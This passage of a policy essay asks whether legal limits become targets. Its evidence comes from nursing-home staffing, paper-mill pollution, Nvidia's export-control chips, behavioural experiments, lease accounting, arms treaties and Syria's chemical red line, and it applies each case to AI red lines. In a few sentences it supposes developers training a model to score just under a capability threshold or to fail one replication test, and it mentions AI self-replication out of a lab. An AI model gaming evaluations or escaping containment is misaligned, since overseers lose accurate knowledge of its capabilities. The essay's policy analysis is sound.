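Some nursing homes treated the legal minimum as a target but fell short of it. In 2018 California raised the minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours and added a separate minimum for aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024) report in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* that total staffing rose by 4.8% compared with neighbouring states, but about one home in ten still fell short of the new total and about three in ten missed the minimum for aides.

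Overall, minimums seem to have raised staffing. The largest recent study, by Rachel Werner and colleagues, covered nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states over 14 years. It found that minimums increased care without forcing homes to close, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An hour of nursing is probably worth more to a resident in a badly staffed home than in a good one, so even a minimum that left the average unchanged could do some good. Still, part of the gain in badly staffed homes can come with a loss in well-staffed ones.

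### Paper mills that stay far below their limits

American paper mills pollute far less than the law allows, which is evidence that companies do not generally treat a legal limit as a target. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) tracked water pollution from 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged about 30% of the solid particles that their permits allowed and less than 40% of the organic waste, which uses up the oxygen in a river as it decays. Only about 1% of mills broke a limit in a typical month.

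State regulators issued only 39 relevant fines in this period, averaging about $32,700. But in the year after a regulator fined one mill, the other mills in the state cut their organic waste by about 6% and their solids by about 8%. Even the cleanest mills discharged less, although those nearer the limit tended to cut more. When Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines to other mills, the effect almost disappeared, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the cuts.

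Even a mill discharging at 40% of its limit has reason to worry about fines, because discharges vary a lot. Mills that usually stayed below half of their limit committed about half of the violations for organic waste. In the model, a fine on a neighbouring mill leads managers to expect stricter enforcement, so they choose a lower average discharge. As the model predicts, mills with a greater risk of an accidental breach cut their organic waste by more.

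Accidents explained the cuts in solids less well. Shimshack and Ward think these cuts were partly a side effect of mills trying to avoid fines for organic waste, because the same treatment removes both pollutants.

The model cannot explain the whole margin, though. *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz, 2001), a progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, examined other data on organic waste, mostly from wastewater treatment plants. The usual limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants often averaged about 6. Plants with more variable discharges did pollute less on average. But Horowitz calculated that even with no random variation, plants would discharge only about 60% of what their permits allowed, whereas the simple model predicts 100%.

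Horowitz attributes most of the difference to pressure from local communities. Managers may also not realise how far below the limit they are, because the monthly figures vary so much. The pressure seems to be weaker in poor areas, and between 10% and 25% of the plants were not over-complying at all. Horowitz also wondered whether managers use the legal limit as a benchmark to persuade the community that they are doing a good job. If they do, the limit might help the community hold them to account, or it might give them an easy excuse, but Horowitz had no evidence either way.

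The model also implies that small details of enforcement can affect how close to the limit plants operate. A yearly average varies less than a monthly one, so plants could safely move closer to the limit if regulators checked only the yearly figure. Horowitz expected tradable permits to let plants move even closer. A plant could buy permits after a bad month and sell them after a good one, and so could average exactly what its permit allowed without paying a net penalty.

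Neither study compares plants before and after a limit was introduced. They show that a company can operate under a limit for years without moving closer to it, but not whether introducing the limit made careful operators less careful. The nursing-home studies are better evidence on that question, and their results are less reassuring.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest AI example of a company designing around a threshold concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it reached both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for how fast the chip exchanges data with others. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia's A100 reached. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but did not need a licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.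 Nvidia later modified a newer chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800.

A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test and set new thresholds for a chip's processing power and its processing power per unit of area, which covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then developed the H20, which Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as "specially designed to meet U.S. export limits". The H20 scored 2,368 on the government's measure of processing power, 98.7% of the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. A chip's rated performance hardly varies, so its designers, like a nursing home with 99 beds, didn't need to leave a margin.

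The H20 also resembled the nursing homes that met their minimum with aides. It had a fraction of the H100's processing power, which the rule counted, but it could move data in and out of its memory faster. The thresholds did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a large AI model after training.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that still enabled AI, she would control the new chip the next day. The government took until April 2025 to halt sales of Nvidia's H20, and it reversed that decision three months later. It then allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's score, so by then the technical threshold mattered less than the terms of the deal. Under the deal, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect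 a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

On 16 November 2026, the week President Trump was due to visit China, the US government tightened the controls again. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, one gap had been that a Chinese company unable to buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, even though it had US approval to sell it there.

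Nvidia, which had spent years designing chips up to the export limit, decided to stay inside it. The decision came days after the departure of Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had negotiated the H200 arrangement, so it may owe more to a change of leadership than to any general tendency. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The Trump administration was also divided over how to regulate these sales (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). A company that can't predict where the limit will be next year has a commercial reason to stay well inside it, much as the paper mills did after a neighbour was fined.

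Companies that bunch in this way would otherwise have crossed the line. Without any thresholds, Nvidia would presumably have kept selling China the A100 and H100, and most of the Californian homes with 99 beds would have been larger. Among the studies here, only those of nursing-home staffing show firms that were comfortably in compliance moving closer to the legal minimum.

### What applies to an absolute ban

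An absolute ban has no numerical threshold, so governments cannot literally bunch just short of one. For example, a government either lets an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons or it doesn't. Officials may still look for the closest practice that the ban allows.

The example of the nursing-home cuts applies only partly to AI prohibitions, for a similar reason. A home with four hours of nursing per resident could compare that with a legal minimum of three and conclude that it was overspending, but a developer can't work out from a ban on self-replication how many people to employ to test a medical chatbot.

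A ban based on a capability threshold does set a numerical limit. The model suggests that how close developers come to that limit would then depend on the precision of the test. If a system's score varied widely from one run to the next, a cautious developer would have to stop well short of the threshold. A more precise test would let the developer come closer. Regulators would want the precise test for other reasons, but they should not expect it to widen the margin of safety.

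The model also applies to a ban on something that can happen by accident, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory. The developer then chooses how likely the accident is by weighing the cost of precautions against the cost of a breach. Suppose twenty companies each accept a 1% chance of such an accident per year. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one company has one is about 18% a year, even though each company might think of itself as very careful. Larger fines would help only up to a point, because no company can pay more than it owns, and the worst accidents could do far more damage than that.

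Evidence from paper mills suggests that visible enforcement against one company makes others more careful, including those already well within the law. The same should happen with AI if somebody enforces the ban. But regulators could punish the mills for frequent small violations, while violations of an AI red line should be rare and may be disastrous. To get the same effect, regulators would probably have to penalise lesser failures, such as skipping a required test or hiding the result.

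Perhaps the most useful question for AI is whether precautions against the banned danger also reduce other dangers. The mills' treatment plants removed both pollutants at once, while the nursing homes paid for extra aides partly by cutting other staff. A developer that prevents self-replication by securing its computers also makes its models harder to steal, but training a model to fail one particular replication test protects against little else.

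## How explicit rules affect people's own sense of responsibility

The factory managers in the model cared only about costs and fines. Real managers also have a conscience, and one version of the objection is that an explicit rule weakens it. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out, meaning that an outside demand displaces a motive people already had. They have mostly studied it in short experiments, often with students and small sums of money.

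Engineers at an AI company might notice that their companion chatbot keeps lonely users talking late into the night. Without any red lines, somebody at the release meeting has to ask whether it is right to sell such a product. Once the company has a short list of bans, people at the meeting can ask the easier question of whether the chatbot breaks any of them, and move on because it doesn't. Ann Tenbrunsel, who studies business ethics at the University of Notre Dame, made a similar criticism of codes of conduct in a talk described in City Ethics' *Institutional Corruption Conference IV*. She said that people too often concentrate on the standards and neglect the objectives behind them.

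The engineers may also take the bans as a sign that governments don't trust them, and so be less willing to do more than the law requires. They may also infer from the list what other people care about. If it names self-replication but not the exploitation of lonely people, they may conclude that few people object to the chatbot. Such inferences can also help, because a developer who had never thought much about self-replication learns that governments consider it intolerable.

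### When one player imposes a minimum on another

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on distrust, a game between an agent and a principal. The agent had 120 points and could give up any number of them, and the principal received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if not, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed one.

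Many agents were generous when the principal left them free, and most of them gave less when the principal set a minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 points, compared with 23.0 when left free. With a minimum of 5, they gave 12.2, compared with 25.1. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because the extra points it forced selfish agents to give almost offset what the generous ones held back. Most of the agents who gave less under a minimum said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

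The lowest minimum did the most damage, which should worry anyone who wants states to agree on a lowest common denominator. But the effect may be smaller than it first seemed. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. Agents again resented control, but usually not enough to make it significantly less effective. They then ran the game with another 228 people, who received the same fee whatever they chose, and this time the resentment outweighed the benefits of control. People may therefore exaggerate when they describe how they would react to a rule, and an executive's warning that regulation will reduce the staff's commitment is weak evidence that it will.

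The effect of a minimum also depends on who imposes it and on whom. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that monitoring damages motivation most when the relationship is personal. In a version of the game where the players first made an informal agreement, control no longer harmed motivation if the minimum bound both of them. An AI treaty would bind every developer in the participating countries and would come from distant governments, so an engineer would have less reason to take it personally than an order from a suspicious boss.

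A minimum can displace voluntary effort even if nobody feels distrusted. In 1993 James Andreoni tested this by giving the members of small groups tokens, which they could keep or put into a shared fund that benefited everyone. Members who were free to choose put in 2.78 tokens on average. In other groups the first two tokens were compulsory, and members put in an average of 3.35, including 1.35 voluntary ones. The compulsory tokens had displaced 1.43 voluntary ones, or about 71% of the compulsory amount. Standard theory predicted 100%, because a person who cares only about the size of the fund should treat a compulsory token like a voluntary one. The fund still ended up about a fifth larger than without compulsion.

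Andreoni's players gave fewer voluntary tokens because the compulsory ones served the same purpose. Testing an AI system for self-replication doesn't replace testing its medical advice, so a developer who cares about patients has no similar reason to do less for them. But if the company pays for both kinds of test from one safety budget, the compulsory tests may still displace the voluntary ones.

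### Late parents in Haifa

An official penalty can also make people feel less obliged to behave well, as Gneezy and Rustichini found in *A Fine is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (then about $2.70) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late.

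Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week. Over the twelve weeks of the fine, the average doubled to about 16. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, at nearly 19 in the last four weeks. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini gave two explanations and could not decide between them. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. Or they may have avoided being late because they didn't know how the centre would respond to repeated lateness, and thought it might even expel the child. Once the centre introduced the fine, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they would face, and they had no reason to change their minds when the centre withdrew it.

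The explanation based on guilt is hard to apply to AI red lines, because people are unlikely to read a ban on helping to build nerve agents as permission to do it for a fee. The explanation based on uncertainty is more troubling, because it could apply to conduct outside the ban. A company considering releasing a risky hacking tool can't be sure today how governments would react. If governments signed a treaty that punished three other activities but not hacking, the company would have some reason to worry less about their reaction.

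The Haifa result doesn't appear everywhere. In an online survey about a similar situation, respondents were less willing to be late when there was a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. Late pick-ups also didn't rise when a French city introduced fines at its day-care centres. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and had justified it by the burden on staff. It charged more for longer delays, and as a last resort it could still exclude a child. The policy therefore reminded parents that lateness was unfair to staff, and parents knew they could face worse than a fine. Both of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations would predict a better result in those conditions.

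### Business decisions and ethical decisions

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, looked more directly at how people understand a choice. Participants played managers in a polluting industry that had promised an expensive cleanup of its emissions. Those who faced a weak system of inspections and penalties cooperated less than those who faced none. In a second study, they found that sanctions led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, which likely explains the result. A manager who sees it that way will reason like the factory managers in the model and won't find a weak fine worth avoiding.

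How people see a decision can greatly affect what they do. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), Tenbrunsel reported that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision as an ethical one, but only about 44% did when they saw the same decision as a business one. Those figures alone don't prove causation, since honest people may be quicker to notice an ethical question. *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) did show that seeing a decision as business had a causal effect on whether people misrepresented the facts. People who saw it that way differed in how they weighed costs and benefits, how much they cared about others and how abstractly they thought. Changing these ways of thinking could reduce or increase the misrepresentation, so the effect is not inevitable.

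These experiments are evidence against weakly enforced red lines in particular. A treaty that banned self-replicating AI but punished violations with a small fine could make even the banned conduct look like a business decision. The robust enforcement proposed in the Global Call would reduce this danger.

### Leases that last 74% of an asset's life

Accounting offers evidence from professionals who have worked under precise rules for decades. For many years American companies had to record a lease as a debt if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. A company that leased an aeroplane for 74% of its useful life could therefore keep the debt off its balance sheet, provided the lease also passed the other tests, even though it was economically almost the same as a 75% lease.

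In a study published in 2002, Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley asked 253 auditors at a large accounting firm about clients who had tried to manipulate their reported earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts. When an accounting standard was precise, managers tended to design a transaction to satisfy it, and auditors were less likely to demand a correction, presumably because the client had technically complied. When a standard was vague, managers relied on convenient judgements instead, which auditors also found hard to challenge. Precision seems to have had a clearer effect on how managers manipulated earnings than on whether they did.

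Experimental evidence suggests that the precision of a standard also affects how aggressively executives report their companies' finances. Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced preparers of financial statements to classify a lease. Some applied a standard with precise cut-offs, while others applied one that left more to their judgement. Those with the precise standard were more likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which made the company look less indebted. An executive who can't point to a number has to worry that a regulator or a court will disagree later.

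A developer could likewise train a model to score just under an AI capability threshold on the official test, and an outside inspector might feel unable to object, like the auditors whose clients had complied with the letter of a standard. But Agoglia and his co-authors compared a precise rule with a broad one covering the same leases. Their result is a reason to prefer a broad duty where governments would accept one. It doesn't suggest that executives would have reported more honestly with no lease standard at all.

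### How a rule can strengthen a norm

Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2008) tried to separate what a law asks of people from the rewards and penalties attached to it. Their participants could contribute to a shared fund, and the rules stated a minimum each person was supposed to give. Galbiati and Vertova varied this minimum while keeping the financial gain from contributing an extra unit the same. People who faced a higher minimum gave more on average, although they had no additional financial reason to.

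This supports the idea that law can strengthen a norm by stating it. It also suggests that people take a low minimum as guidance, and a short list of AI bans requires very little. The stated minimum couldn't sustain cooperation by itself, since contributions fell as the game went on. An unexpected increase in the minimum raised them only temporarily, and an unexpected reduction didn't make the decline steeper.

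People also consider who made the rule. In three studies, Mulder and Nelissen, in *When Rules Really Make a Difference*, found that a rule requiring cooperation could give people a personal moral norm of cooperating, but not if a self-interested leader introduced it. When monitoring was imperfect, rules increased cooperation only if the leader who introduced them made sacrifices too. Developers might therefore take a red line more seriously if it came from scientists with nothing to gain than if a leading company proposed it to slow down competitors.

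*The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) found across five studies that specific rules led to ethical decisions more reliably than general ones, an advantage that the accounting studies miss. People found it harder to justify to themselves breaking a specific rule, and the studies ruled out greater fear of getting caught as the explanation. The accountants found room for excuses under precise standards because they could redesign the transaction. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is much harder to get around this way, although a ministry might try by giving an officer three minutes to approve the system's recommendation.

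A specific and absolute rule can also protect employees who refuse an order. An engineer who thinks a release is unwise has to persuade people who have more authority and a deadline to meet. If a rule bans the release outright, the engineer only has to show that the rule applies. Military law similarly protects soldiers by requiring them to disobey plainly unlawful orders.

The 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen without such a rule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets recommended a delay because of the cold. The company's managers were asked to make a "management decision" and chose to go ahead. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing its crew of seven. According to The Dish, Tenbrunsel thinks the phrase helped the managers lose sight of the lives at stake.

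The engineers also had no written limit to cite, because NASA's criteria for launching a shuttle set no minimum temperature for the joints in the boosters. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme at NASA, objected that the engineers were proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch. If a limit had existed, they could have settled the matter by checking the temperature. Supporters of red lines can reasonably cite this as a case for having them, but critics can reply that NASA already had a list of limits, and that a manager used it to dismiss a danger that wasn't on it.

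### From these experiments to AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether red lines have a legitimation effect on AI developers. Researchers could test this by describing the companion chatbot to several hundred AI engineers, telling half of them about a treaty that bans self-replication and nuclear launch decisions, and asking them all whether they would release the chatbot. The answers would be hypothetical, and so might overstate the effect, but a clear difference between the groups would be the first real evidence that the effect exists among developers, the people who matter most here.

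The existing experiments differ from AI red lines in several ways, most of which weaken the objection. They generally involve fines or minimums for ordinary conduct, such as collecting a child late or giving up a few points. A ban on grave harm expresses condemnation, which a small fine doesn't. Most of the experiments also measured how people responded to the rule itself, or how far they exceeded it. Few tested whether banning one kind of conduct made people careless about another, which is what critics of red lines mostly fear.

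The effect could also be worse in companies than in individuals. Participants in an experiment make their choices within an hour or so, and any change in how they see a decision may wear off by the next day. A company can make the change permanent by using a release form that has a box for each red line and no others. New employees would then learn to ask whether a product is allowed without ever having asked whether it is right. On the other hand, a company can employ a safety team whose whole job is to ask whether a product is right, and the experiments with students had no equivalent.

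Tenbrunsel and colleagues (2000), in *Understanding the influence of environmental standards on judgments and choices*, found that people judged environmental proposals more favourably if they conformed to a standard, regardless of how well they protected the environment. People might likewise favour a chatbot that passed every red-line test, even if the tests had nothing to do with its effect on lonely users. But in the second study, the preference for following the prescribed means over achieving the goal could be reversed by having people evaluate two proposals together. People deciding whether to release the chatbot could similarly compare it with a version that doesn't keep users talking past their bedtime.

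## What weapons limits did to the weapons they left out

When a treaty caps one measurable quantity, governments in an arms race can seek an advantage in another. Economists call this substitution. It gives governments a reason to build the weapons a treaty leaves out, even if they find those weapons no more acceptable than before. Substitution can produce the build-up that critics of red lines predict without any legitimation effect, so the two are easy to confuse.

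Suppose a navy spends £60 million a year on battleships and £40 million on cruisers, which are smaller and faster. A treaty then makes it cut battleship spending by £40 million, and it puts half of the savings into cruisers. Cruiser spending rises to £60 million, and newspapers will report a cruiser race, but total spending has fallen from £100 million to £80 million. The treaty increases danger only if a pound spent on cruisers adds more than twice as much danger as a pound spent on battleships. More generally, if a share s of the savings moves to the uncapped weapon, and each pound spent there is d times as dangerous, the cap reduces danger as long as s × d is less than 1.

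A legitimation effect would produce extra weapons, such as cruisers that the navy hadn't planned and that ministers justified by citing the treaty. Knowing each side's building plans from before it signed helps identify this effect.

### Battleships and cruisers

In 1921 the United States was building fifteen battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. In February 1922 both countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with Britain, France and Italy. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to less.

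The treaty let a navy build as many cruisers as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Britain wanted a high limit partly because it meant to keep a new class of nearly 10,000 tons. Most cruisers of the time were much smaller. The US Navy's latest class, for example, displaced about 7,000 tons and had 6-inch guns.

All five navies then built cruisers at or near the limit, because an admiral who ordered a 7,000-ton ship had to expect it to meet a 10,000-ton one. Britain had long trade routes to protect and would have preferred many smaller ships. At the 1927 Geneva conference it asked for about 70 cruisers, while the Americans wanted fewer and bigger ones, and the talks collapsed. Two years later the US Congress authorised fifteen more cruisers. The three largest navies finally agreed in London in 1930 to limit cruisers with 8-inch guns to 18 for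 the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

The Washington Naval Treaty probably made cruisers bigger, since it gave every navy the same size limit to build up to, but it is less clear that it caused the cruiser race. Before the conference met, Japan was already planning cruisers with 8-inch guns, and American designers had been sketching ships of about 10,000 tons. The negotiators also hadn't meant to approve a race. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing a limit on the total tonnage of cruisers and other smaller surface warships too. That part of his proposal failed because France would not accept a low limit on submarines, and Britain then would not accept a limit on the ships that hunt submarines.

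Even if the 1922 treaty had caused the whole cruiser race, it would still have prevented more shipbuilding than it encouraged. The London treaty later allowed the three navies a combined 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers. In 1922 the United States alone had abandoned eleven unfinished battleships and battlecruisers that would have totalled roughly 460,000 tons. Some of those ships might never have been finished, because Congress was already tired of paying for them, but Britain and Japan also gave up large programmes.

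American politics provides better evidence for a legitimation effect. For years Congress paid for fewer ships than the treaties allowed. In 1934 it passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised a navy of full treaty strength, and by 1939 the United States had 18 heavy cruisers, the treaty maximum. Supporters of a bigger navy could present the legal maximum as the proper size of the fleet. They also had other reasons, including Japan's invasion of Manchuria and the need for shipyard jobs during the Depression, so the treaties may only have given them a target.

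Designers looked for whatever the rules didn't count. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a carrier of about 8,000 tons. The London treaty later closed that loophole. When heavy cruisers were capped, Japan built "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced the guns with 8-inch ones. The London treaty also exempted most ships under 600 tons, so Japan built torpedo boats that carried so many weapons for their size that one capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of its crew.

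### Launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to a similar gap. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and American engineers had already learned to fit one missile with several warheads, known as MIRVs, that could each hit a separate target.

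Warhead totals rose steeply under the freeze. According to US government figures, which vary with the method of counting, American strategic warheads increased from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,000 in 1980, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to about 6,000.

The United States had ordered most of its share of this increase before the talks began in 1969. The Pentagon planned 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, or roughly 6,600 warheads in total. The first of these missiles entered service in 1970 and 1971. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs only in 1973, after the agreement, but its designers had started work on the new missiles years earlier.

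Without the freeze, the totals might well have been higher. The Soviet Union had been adding around 200 silos a year in the late 1960s. Five more years at that rate would have added about 1,000, and the new Soviet missiles carried four or more warheads each. The two countries had also agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, which removed one reason for wanting so many warheads. But both already had warhead programmes and mostly continued them.

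Critics had foreseen the problem. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution, led by Senator Edward Brooke, that called for the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend tests of new strategic weapons, including MIRVs. That month each country proposed a ban that the other was bound to reject. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet territory, while the Soviet one banned production but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

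The negotiators left out warheads because they couldn't agree on them, as their predecessors had left out cruisers. But the agreement did affect what happened next. Within weeks of the signing, the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that his support for it depended on money for new weapons, including a submarine, a bomber and a cruise missile, which the freeze did not cover. Laird was using the treaty to argue for spending that Congress might otherwise have refused, which goes beyond substituting unrestricted weapons for restricted ones.

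The other came in November 1974, when President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in Vladivostok. They agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The United States had fewer of both at the time, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy MIRVs. Senator Henry Jackson complained that the ceilings were far too high. Ford told reporters that the country had an obligation to keep its forces up to the ceiling. He was treating a maximum as a minimum, a clear example of what critics of red lines fear.

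SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 and finally limited the number of warheads per missile, to 10 on a new land-based missile and 14 on a submarine-launched one. The US Senate never ratified it, though both sides mostly kept to it until 1986. The limits were so high that the Soviet arsenal kept growing, to over 10,000 strategic warheads by 1990.

### From START to no treaty at all

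The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, limited each side to 6,000 warheads by the end of 2001. The United States and the Soviet Union had declared about 10,500 and 10,300 under its counting rules, and both sides met the deadline. The limit later fell to 2,200 under a 2002 treaty and to 1,550 under New START, which took full effect in 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Much of the decline is explained by the end of the Cold War, since the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia could hardly afford its arsenal. But the treaties show that a ceiling need not push the total up if it counts the right thing and is low enough.

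There was still some substitution, because New START limited deployed warheads and governments could put the ones they removed into storage. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile that February, of which about 1,770 were deployed. Many of the stored warheads could go back onto missiles. The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, and ignored short-range weapons. In its 2024 compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged that Russia was probably near the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly.

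New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, and President Trump at first called that a good idea. But by January, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he was saying "if it expires, it expires" and promising a better agreement. He wanted one that included China, which had never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons. China's stockpile had nearly tripled since 2020, to more than 600 warheads.

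New START's expiry is a rough test of its ceiling. Arsenals should now grow if the ceiling had been holding governments back, but change little if it had mainly given them a number to build up to. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. An American official indicated that US forces would expand only if the president ordered it.

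The US Air Force has said it is ready to carry out such an order. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* explains that earlier treaties had reduced each Minuteman missile to a single warhead. Some of the missiles would need new parts to carry more, and it is unclear how long that would take. The submarines also have room for more missiles, because the Navy had sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each to comply with New START.

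Talks on a replacement have hardly moved. Kommersant reported that by August there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

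Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have added warheads on a large scale in the first ten months without New START's ceiling. This is weak evidence that the ceiling had not been restraining them much, because ten months is short for a nuclear programme and each government has said it is watching the other. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could move faster in a race to add warheads.

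### The red line on chemical weapons in Syria

The treaties above set numerical ceilings, but an AI red line would be a categorical ban. The closest military comparison is probably President Barack Obama's warning on 20 August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, which made the phrase "red line" famous. He said that moving or using chemical weapons would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculations about using force.

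Critics, among them Senator John McCain, objected that the red line on chemical weapons let President Bashar al-Assad believe he could go on killing people by other means. Their concern was that the United States would tolerate such killing, even though the laws of war already forbade attacks on civilians with any weapon. Assad had reason to conclude that the United States would probably not intervene over shells and bombs, however many people they killed.

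Conventional weapons caused nearly all the deaths in Syria's civil war. The UN human rights office estimated that the war killed about 307,000 civilians between March 2011 and March 2021. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, attributed about 1,500 deaths to chemical attacks, which is roughly 0.5% of that number. It attributed more than 11,000 civilian deaths to barrel bombs, containers of explosives and scrap metal that government helicopters dropped on towns. The United States attacked Syrian government forces in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, both times in response to chemical attacks.

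The timing counts against the idea that the red line set off the conventional killing. The UN reported that deaths rose from around 1,000 a month in the summer of 2011 to more than 5,000 a month from July 2012, and Obama did not announce the red line until late August. By then the government had been shelling cities for months. Still, the red line could have removed some restraint later. A 0.5% increase in conventional deaths would have been enough to cancel out the benefit of preventing every chemical death on record.

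That comparison understates the ban's benefit, because it cannot count the deaths the ban prevented. On 21 August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin at Ghouta, near Damascus. The Syrian Network counted about 1,140 people killed, while the US government put the number at 1,429. Obama prepared to strike, but Russia and the United States instead agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty banning them. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. International inspectors announced in January 2016 that all of the declared stock had been destroyed.

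Supporters of the red line reply that it was never meant to end the war, and that it took most of the chemical weapons from a government that had just shown how many people sarin could kill in an hour. It also kept those weapons away from Islamic State, which overran much of eastern Syria in the summer of 2014. By the Syrian Network's figures, all the other chemical attacks of the war killed about a third as many people as the one on Ghouta. The stock of 1,300 tons could have supplied many more attacks like it.

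But the government had not declared its whole stock, and it used sarin again in 2017, killing around 90 people in Khan Shaykhun. It also switched to chlorine, which any country may own for purposes such as treating water but may not use as a weapon. A 2019 count by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin found 336 chemical attacks, about 90% of them after Ghouta and most of them with chlorine. The attacks became more frequent and, on average, far less deadly. This was also substitution, though the ban covered chlorine attacks too.

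The agreement gave critics a second argument, which was that governments that had wanted Assad gone now needed him to stay in office long enough to hand over the weapons. That winter his helicopters dropped large numbers of barrel bombs on Aleppo. He might have held back if the United States had carried out its strikes, but John Kerry, the US secretary of state, had promised that they would be "unbelievably small". Strikes that limited would probably not have stopped a conventional war, so the ban probably saved lives compared with having no red line. It looks much worse than a broader effort to protect civilians, but Obama had already declined for two years to begin one.

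### A ceiling on how well AI predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on AI that was closer to SALT than to the ban on chemical weapons. The proposal began with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

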